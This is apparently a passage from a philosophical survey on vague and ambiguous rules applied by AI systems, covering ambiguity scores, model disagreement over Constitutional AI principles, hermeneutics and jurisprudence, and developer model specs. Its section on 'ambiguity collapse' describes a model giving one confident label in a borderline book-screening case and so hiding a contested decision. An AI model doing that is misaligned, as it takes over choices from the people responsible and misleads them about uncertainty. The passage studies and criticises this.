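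Tabach has planned but not run a survey of how people would interpret the ten words, and the ranking from weak to strong is Tabach's own. The experiment therefore shows that one model, in one invented task, separated the words coarsely, but not that people would separate them more finely. Contextualists would expect the right amount for "slightly" to vary with the situation, and a user may have no exact amount in mind, so 78 and 80 per cent could both satisfy her. Raising the share from 75 to 80 per cent is a plausible response to "slightly", but hardly to "drastically".

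### Measuring how far interpreters disagree

In October 2026, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, proposed a way to score how ambiguous a rule is. They ask a group of raters two questions about each of a list of cases: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who answers "yes" and then "no" counts as 1, one who answers "no" and then "yes" counts as 0, and one who gives the same answer twice counts as 0.5. If x is the raters' average, their disagreement about the case is

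4x(1 − x),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when x is 0.5. The rule's score is the average over all the cases.

Suppose ten visitors to a park judge whether the rule against vehicles permits a hoverboard. If five are sure that it does and five are sure that it does not, the score is 1. It is also 1 if all ten think the rule neither permits nor prohibits hoverboards, or if all ten think it does both. Dong and colleagues can distinguish the first situation from the other two by dividing the score into a part due to each rater's indecision and a part due to differences between raters. The divided score still cannot distinguish a rule that does not address a case from one that contradicts itself, although the two problems have different remedies.

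To test the method, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies on campus speech and took 20 cases from real controversies. Thirty American adults rated each policy. The researchers then had a language model play a range of invented stakeholders and answer the same questions. The human and model rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This agreement is moderate and covers only one topic, but asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. The researchers also warn that their way of generating cases may miss ambiguity that appears only in cases no policy author would have anticipated.

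Disagreement over rules matters particularly to developers who use written rules to train AI. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers against written principles, known as a constitution, and its developers use the comparisons for training. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. They asked five other models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85 per cent. Dong and colleagues cite a similar finding by Clifford and colleagues, that different models applying the same constitution agreed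 only 73 per cent of the time.

These figures need careful reading, because one dissenter among the five models was enough to break agreement. If every question had a clear answer and each model independently got 13 per cent of them wrong, the five would fail to agree about half the time. With an error rate of 32 per cent, they would fail to agree about 85 per cent of the time. He and colleagues also reworded the rules. One original rule required a model to choose whichever of two responses most supported freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood, while the new version required every response to support them. It is hard to say whether a response about spreadsheets complies, so some of the disagreement may concern rules that have no bearing on the conversation.

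He and his colleagues then told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, using twelve strategies from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest without this guidance. A supervaluationist could describe an instruction to read narrowly as removing some of the sharpenings. If the models then agree, they may only be following the same instruction, so their agreement doesn't show that the rule had that meaning all along.

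None of these measurements can show whether vague words have hidden boundaries. Judges will disagree about borderline cases if there is a boundary that nobody can locate, because they will place it differently, and also if there is no boundary, because nothing makes one answer right. On both views, a small change of wording could easily change a verdict in the middle of the range but would seldom change one at the ends. Asking a million interpreters instead of five would not help, since an even split would fit both views equally well. The views differ over how confident someone should be about a borderline case and what she should do about it, and counting verdicts does not measure either of these.

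### One label where people would have argued

Newsom's question to ChatGPT rested on the assumptions that "landscaping" either covers the trampoline or does not, and that a good enough model can be used to find out which. Purushothama and colleagues tested the second assumption, while Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) question the first in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*.

One of their examples comes from Iowa, where a law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023, a school district used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book. The Bible has passages that gesture towards sex acts, so it is a borderline case, but an answer of "yes" or "no" gives no sign of that. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

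1. Some terms have several legitimate interpretations, which give different answers in some cases.
2. People normally settle such cases by debating them, giving reasons and allowing appeals.
3. A model that has to give one label adopts one interpretation without any of this.
4. Its answer looks like a straightforward application of the term.
5. So the model takes over a decision that people would have debated, and hides that there was a decision to make.

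A librarian would also have had to keep the Bible or remove it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that models differ from librarians in three ways. First, models are so cheap and convenient that one model's habits can affect a huge number of decisions. Second, people tend to treat a model's answer as final. Third, an institution's ruling, unlike a model's, normally has a known author and reasons that others can challenge. This third difference depends on the institution as much as on the model, since a librarian may give no reasons, and a school district that uses a model can still let parents appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful at all.

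An epistemicist would reject the first premise for vague terms, if "legitimate" means that no interpretation is more correct than the others. On her view, a passage either depicts a sex act or does not. She would also reject the conclusion that the model made a decision, because she thinks it guessed at a fact. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" for both vague words and words with several distinct meanings. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and an epistemicist can agree that somebody has to choose which of these a policy covers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set aside the question of whether legal meaning is always determinate.

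Much of the worry remains even if there is always a right answer. If nobody can know whether the Bible passage depicts a sex act, a model's unqualified "yes" hides the fact that the answer is unknown. The district still has to decide what to do with the book. Removing a permitted book and keeping a prohibited one are different mistakes, and the people responsible for the library should weigh them. If thousands of districts use the same model, they will also all make the same mistakes. But an epistemicist cannot accept that debate would have settled what the words meant, though it might still have helped people decide what to do.

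Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one remedy, which comes from Dave Wilner's account of content moderation. A model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who wrote the policy. But Purushothama and colleagues found that verdicts can also change with wording that should make no difference, so the method may send people many clear cases. It may also miss cases that the policy's writers never considered. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish cases that fall between two categories from cases that fit none of the available categories. If a policy doesn't cover something, its paraphrases probably won't either, and the model may then give the same verdict every time.

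### Whether principles determine their own application

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles could remove the need for interpretation. A general principle such as "avoid harm" leaves open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight it has against other principles. Two people can therefore follow the same principle and reasonably reach different verdicts. Razeghi concludes that someone, or some part of the training process, has to supply a judgement that the principle does not contain.

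Razeghi cites as evidence a study by Buyl and colleagues of the comparisons between pairs of answers that developers use to train models. In some comparisons, all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, but in a large portion of the data the principles conflicted or none of them favoured either answer. The label records only which answer the labeller chose, so nobody can tell from it how the labeller weighed the principles.

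The claim that principles do not "determine" a verdict could mean that they make no answer right, or that nobody can work out the right answer from them. The comparisons support only the second reading, which an epistemicist can accept along with Razeghi's conclusion. Conflict also differs from vagueness, because two precise rules can conflict, as when one requires a reply within an hour and another forbids replies at night.

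Razeghi also notes that a system given an unclear request might ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited, and that a test cannot show how often it would do each of these if it only compares answers that someone else wrote. The insurance stories had a similar limit, because the models could answer only for or against coverage and could not ask what the insurer meant by "accessory".

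In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI systems with judges, who have long had to decide cases that the rules do not settle. H. L. A. Hart thought that a court must balance competing interests in such cases. He said it is hard to regulate the future because of our "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The second fits the hoverboard case well, because the people who made the park's rule, besides not foreseeing hoverboards, had never decided how much risk to pedestrians they would accept for the riders' enjoyment.

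Caputo describes two other approaches to such cases. Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to find the answers that fit past decisions and choose the one that general moral principles best support, which Caputo likens to Constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein wanted judges to reason by analogy from earlier cases, so that people could agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Some researchers have proposed guiding AI systems by examples in a similar way. Caputo points out that each approach relies on the other. Examples partly determine what a rule against vehicles means, but someone comparing a hoverboard with roller skates needs a principle to decide which similarities matter. Using a collection of examples therefore still requires the judgement that Razeghi describes.

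In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that constitutions and similar documents are plain text, with no account of what values are or how they support each other. They want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which would represent the reasons behind a value so that a system could apply it in new situations. If the park's rule came with the reason that fast machines endanger pedestrians, a system could use that reason to help decide whether the rule covers a new vehicle such as a hoverboard. Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are still mostly theoretical. Reasons can also be vague, since "endanger" has borderline cases too.

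### What developers tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need "good judgment" when their instructions do not cover a situation, but must still respect what people intend and accept human oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

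Context can reveal an unstated preference only if the person has formed one, and the clinic manager had formed none about the child's two mothers. "Good judgment" might therefore mean either finding the right answer or making a sensible decision when no right answer exists. OpenAI does not commit to either meaning in its explanation.

The Spec's value of honesty raises the same question. Newsroom America reports that models should be truthful about their uncertainty. In a borderline case like the two-thirds-full glass, an epistemicist would want the model to say "I don't know", while many of her opponents would want it to say that the rule leaves the matter unsettled. A developer who trains a model to give one of these replies has taken a side in the dispute, perhaps without meaning to.

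Anthropic's early principles for Constitutional AI also leave the question open. Under one principle quoted by He et al., the model should choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. The principle does not define "ethical", and a model could follow it in clear cases whether or not the word has a determinate meaning. He et al. complain that many such principles are too vague to follow reliably, though they accept that broad rules adapt better to an uncertain future.

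Developers can also explain a rule by giving examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The designers of "bluege" could make the same mistake by offering as an example a shade they had already stipulated to be bluege. That shade is bluege on all ten sharpenings, so the example would exclude none of them. Declaring shade 5 bluege would exclude five sharpenings, but it would require the designers to make a new decision about the word.
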